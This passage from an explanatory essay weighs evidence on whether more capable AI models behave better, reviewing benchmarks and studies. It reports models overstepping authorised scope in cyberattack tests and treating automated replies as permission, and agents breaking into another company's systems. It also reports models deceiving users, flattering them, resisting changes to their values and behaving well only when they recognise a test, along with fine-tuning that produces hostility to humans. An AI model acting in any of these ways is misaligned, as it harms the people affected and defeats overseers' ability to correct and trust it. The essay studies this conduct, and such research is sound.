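The rise from 0.2 to 0.31 is modest, and its size depends mostly on the figure of 0.5, which the two sides dispute. A critic who thinks evolution would have made clever humans kinder anyway might replace 0.5 with 0.9, and the correlation would then leave the probability at 0.2. An optimist who can think of hardly any other explanation for the correlation might use 0.1, which would raise the probability to 0.69.

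Once studies have established that the correlation exists in humans, another human study provides no further evidence about machines, because it is about the same family of minds. Someone who mistakenly treated ten human studies as independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.8 each time and end up about 99% sure of a general link.

The same reasoning applies to a human correlation close to zero, which would be stronger evidence than a positive one. With the figures above, a general link would fail to produce a clear correlation among humans only 10% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no such link:

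(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 0.05

The probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. Someone who is unsure what the human studies show can average the two results, weighted by how likely they think each case is. If they think there is a 40% chance that the true correlation is clearly positive and a 60% chance that it is near zero, the average is about 0.15, which is below the initial 0.2.

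An optimist could answer that questionnaires measure kindness badly and might miss a real link. If they missed it 30% of the time instead of 10%, with the other figures unchanged, finding a correlation near zero would lower the probability to 0.13 instead of 0.05.

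## How capability and conduct are related among AI models

Researchers can also compare AI models with one another. Existing models are the closest thing anyone can test to the systems that the argument's conclusion is about. If more capable models already behaved better, optimists could extrapolate from that trend without having to explain what machines have in common with people.

### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

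In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison. They suspected that many tests of AI safety were really measuring ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results, because models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others.

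They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to places in a ranking. If *d* is the gap between a model's two places and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The numbers in the bread example were already ranks, since both lists contained the numbers one to five. Four of the households differ by one place between the two lists and the fifth has the same place on both, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, as before. A rank correlation uses only the order, so we don't have to decide how much more capable one model is than another. For the same reason, it can't predict how well a future model will behave.

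More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. The correlation was 0.82, so this test of moral knowledge was nearly interchangeable with a test of ability. Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate about as closely.

The tests of behaviour gave the opposite result. In MACHIAVELLI, models play text adventure games in which they can get ahead by seizing power or harming other characters. Scores were arranged so that higher means safer, and their correlation with capability was −0.50, although they differed little between models. For sycophancy, scored the same way, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to more often give users the answer they seemed to want.

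Ren and colleagues list "Smarter AIs will be more moral" among the dubious arguments people give for neglecting machine ethics. They object that such arguments predict measurements badly, and they say that nobody should rely even on their own distinction between moral knowledge and behaviour without measuring. Two tests of behaviour are weak evidence for a general rule. The most capable models in their sample, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are also far behind today's most capable models.

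### The Defining Issues Test

Thompson's evidence that language models grow more ethical concerns what they know rather than how they behave. According to Thompson, Microsoft researchers gave OpenAI's models the Defining Issues Test, and scores rose with each generation, from 29.84 for GPT-3 to 47.41 for GPT-3.5 and 55.68 for GPT-4. GPT-3 scored close to the average for high-school students, and GPT-4 scored well above that for university students.

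In the test's best-known dilemma, a man has to decide whether to steal a drug that might save his wife. People taking the test read 12 considerations and rank the four they think most important, which earn four, three, two and one points. The score is the percentage of points that go to considerations based on general principles rather than self-interest or obedience to the law. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third gets six points out of ten, or 60%.

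A person could get all ten points without caring whether the wife lives. People can also raise their scores at will. In 1983, the psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone asked conservative students to retake the test as a left-wing radical would, and the students' scores rose. They scored higher because they knew which answers a certain kind of person would give, not because they had become more principled. A language model gains this kind of knowledge when it learns to predict text.

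Thompson says the researchers added new dilemmas that GPT-4 could not simply have memorised. In one, a vegetarian community in India will accept a schoolteacher only if he hides the fact that he eats meat. If so, GPT-4 could apply moral ideas to unfamiliar cases, but neither the new dilemmas nor the old ones test its goals.

### Newer comparisons

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60). No leading model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Some of the dishonesty may be obedience, since more capable models are better at following instructions to say something false.

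Other studies find almost no relation. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how readily models use dangerous capabilities with how highly users rate the models in blind votes, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between rating and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most highly rated models, was also among the least safe.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) covers 15 models and allows comparisons between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 and 0.11 points respectively. Models from one company presumably have more similar safety training than models from rival companies, so these comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of capability, though a few pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

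The most careful comparison, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found a weak negative correlation between capability and restraint. It measured capability with tests of general and scientific knowledge, and restraint with fictional scenarios in which models could blackmail somebody or leak confidential information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The correlation was −0.44 among the first 21 models, released in 2024 and 2025, and +0.07 among 19 models added later. Across all 40, it was −0.16.

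Chance could account for the difference between the two groups, because results from small samples are unstable. Wang and colleagues found that two of their safety scores correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at +0.02 across 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

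| Measure (higher is better) | Models | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (Ren and colleagues) | 26 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in games (Ren and colleagues) | 26 | −0.50 |
| Not flattering users (Ren and colleagues) | 26 | −0.67 |
| Honesty under pressure (*The MASK Benchmark*) | 27 | −0.60, with training compute |
| Not blackmailing or leaking (Wang and colleagues) | 40 | −0.16 |
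| Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to bypass safety training (Wang and colleagues) | 41 | 0.34 |

Optimists can point to the last row. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, and more capable models may learn to do this better.

The developer seems to matter at least as much as capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between companies. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking and more than half of the variation in refusing harmful requests. Part of that could be due to chance, because there were so few models per company. Within companies, the correlation between capability and restraint was positive in some cases and negative in others, and averaged −0.14.

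### Generations of models

If developers matter that much, newer models could behave better because their makers have learned how to train them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested and another grades the transcripts. In its first trial, on 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall scores. Both were among the most capable models of the time, as was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often deceived users. The result isn't independent, because Anthropic made both Petri and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it shows that high capability and relatively good conduct can go together.

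It is harder to say how far the good conduct would continue outside a test. The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of the automated auditor's transcripts. A model that recognises a test can behave well because it is being observed. Recognising a test takes some ability, so greater capability could raise test scores without improving conduct outside tests.

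However, a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that newer models broke the limits of their task more often. The institute tested three generations of OpenAI models in a simulated computer network, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the oldest of the three, GPT-5.5, never completed an attack on software outside the agreed scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

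Astra also asked permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This suggests that Astra had some regard for the rules, but not a firm one.

The institute considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the result. Astra may have thought that nothing real was at stake. But such things also happen outside simulations. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

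### Harm takes skill

A further difficulty affects every comparison in which the bad act is hard to do. The chance that a model completes an attack is

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

A model's benevolence affects only whether it attempts an attack. Suppose that Astra succeeds in 90% of its attempts and Sol in 20%. To succeed in 29.2% of runs, Astra would have to make an attempt in 0.292/0.9 ≈ 32% of them. Sol would have to make an attempt in 0.063/0.2 ≈ 32% of runs to succeed in 6.3%. The two models could therefore have been equally willing to attack and differed only in ability.

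These success rates are invented, but the gap in ability is real. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a separate test on a well-defended simulated network, in which GPT-6 Astra reached its goal in every run it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The institute also saw more unauthorised activity of other kinds from Astra, which suggests that it is more willing to act without authorisation, though these activities take skill too.

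The same problem affects some benchmarks. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on a difficult science test. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them.

Weak models look better behaved than they are because they are less able to do harm, and this pushes the correlation between capability and conduct downwards. The negative figures are therefore poor evidence that capability makes models behave worse. For a company whose network an AI has broken into, it matters less whether the model was more willing to do harm or only more able. The same slight willingness to do harm is more dangerous in a more capable model.

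### What models prefer

Asking models about their preferences avoids this problem, because choosing an outcome takes no skill. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made them choose. They then estimated an average value μ for each outcome and a variance σ² for how much that value fluctuates. In their formula, the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

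P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better, because their preferences were more consistent. A weak model might prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, but among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a circle. More than 60% of the time, these models named the outcome they valued most when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum.

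More capable models were more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, as optimists would predict, but equally favourable to gaining power by other means. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. That opposition would be welcome in a kind model but alarming in any other, since a model has reason to keep its goals whether or not they are good.

Some of the values were plainly bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny such a preference if asked directly. They inferred these trade-offs by fitting curves to many forced choices, so there is some reason to doubt the exact numbers. More generally, picking A or B has no consequences for the model, so these results have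 the same weakness as human questionnaires about kindness.

Having consistent preferences is also different from acting consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models go wrong in a steady direction, as a system with a bad goal would, or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of squared error that is due to variance rather than bias. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy has an error-incoherence of 0, because its squared error of 9 is all bias. If it instead read three kilograms too heavy half the time and three too light the other half, its squared error would still be 9, but its error-incoherence would be 1 because the error would all be variance.

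Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family the same questions at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned, the more random its errors became. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

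If the pattern continues, failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal, such as making paperclips. That would be somewhat reassuring, but random errors aren't a sign of kindness. Most of the tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe their models had learned from well-chosen objectives. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as random errors shrink.

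### How little training it takes to change a model's conduct

None of these comparisons shows what happens when someone changes a model's conduct without changing its ability. Betley and colleagues came close to testing this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On eight questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money or arguing that AI should enslave or eliminate humans. The original GPT-4o virtually never did.

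The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. This fits the persona account, in which training selects among characters that a model learned from human writing.

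Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which no single example looks harmful. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect more carefully. They retrained eight models on each of 13 datasets and used 3,202 questions to score eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the subject of the retraining, because a model trained to give bad medical advice would naturally give more of it. Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways.

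Aaronson thinks that separating great intelligence from good goals takes real effort, so it matters how much ability these models lost. If retraining had ruined them, the result would support both him and Railton, who expects a system without moral responsiveness to do worse at other things. Domingues and colleagues point out that the usual method of measuring the effect doesn't distinguish malice from incompetence, since a damaged model may give dangerous advice simply because it has become bad at giving advice.

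Several findings suggest that damage isn't the main cause. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues retrained the same models on the same requests with good answers in place of bad ones, and bad behaviour hardly increased. Retraining itself therefore isn't the cause, though learning bad answers might still do more damage than learning good ones. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues compared how often retrained models gave coherent answers. An earlier model trained on insecure code did so only 67% of the time, which suggests some damage. Models trained on Turner and colleagues' own datasets of bad advice did so 99% of the time and were still misaligned.

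The change inside the model can also be tiny. Turner and colleagues got the effect with a "rank-1 adapter", which leaves the original numbers alone and adds a correction to one of the model's large tables of numbers. If **W** is a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the new table is

**W′** = **W** + **ab**ᵀ

where **a** and **b** are lists of 5,000 numbers each. The correction takes 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in that one table, and a large model has hundreds of such tables.

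Coherence is a weak test of capability, because a model could still write sensible paragraphs after losing its ability to prove theorems. A precise answer to Aaronson would need scores on hard tasks from before and after the training. But the evidence so far is against him on how much effort it takes to make a model behave badly. Betley and colleagues turned a well-behaved model into an often hostile one with a few thousand examples, without intending to.

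Aaronson could reply that the model was decent until researchers trained it on bad behaviour, and that they had to do so to change it. But OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and harmless before releasing it. The experiments therefore compare one kind of training with another, and they don't show which goals a capable system would have if nobody tried to influence them.

The breadth of the effect is more encouraging for optimists. Dishonesty about code led to hostility to humans, so a model's good traits seem to occur together to some extent, as do its bad ones. If that works in both directions, teaching a model to behave well in a few areas might improve its behavior in many others. That would be a link between different kinds of good conduct rather than between good conduct and intelligence.

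### Models that nobody outside the company can test

Like humans, the models in all these studies are a restricted sample. They vary enormously in capability, and Ren and colleagues included models from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to well over a hundred billion. But nearly all of them are language models of similar design, trained on text from much the same sources. The 27 models in *The MASK Benchmark* come from only five families, and the 41 that Wang and colleagues tested come from 12 organisations, half of which contributed fewer than four models each.

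Developers also copy one another's safety training, which reduces the variety among models. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models have more similar preferences than weak models do, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. A new model from a leading company therefore adds less information than an independently developed one would. If the whole industry moved to long reinforcement learning with little human text, as Byrnes expects, the present correlations might not hold.

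Companies also decide which models outsiders get to see, partly based on the models' conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Punto Informatico, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*). Reuters said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Decisions like this can create a correlation between capability and good conduct, just as the village did by driving out people who were both clever and unkind. Suppose that companies train 400 models, 100 for each combination of capable or weak and well or badly behaved, so that the two traits are unrelated. Badly behaved models do more damage if they are capable, so the companies shelve half of those and release everything else. Among the 350 released models, the correlation is

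(100 × 100 − 50 × 100) / √(150 × 200 × 200 × 150) ≈ 0.17

Companies might also hold back models that are both weak and badly behaved, because nobody would pay for them. If they shelved half of those instead, the correlation would be −0.17. Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of filtering is stronger. But as models become more dangerous, safety should become a more common reason for shelving them, so the released models should increasingly appear to support the optimists.

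A company may also bring back a shelved model as a later version. The AI Security Institute had tested one such version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026. If a company keeps retraining a model until it passes the company's own tests, outsiders see only the version that passed. That version may have become better behaved or only better at passing the tests, and seeing the failed versions would help outsiders tell which.
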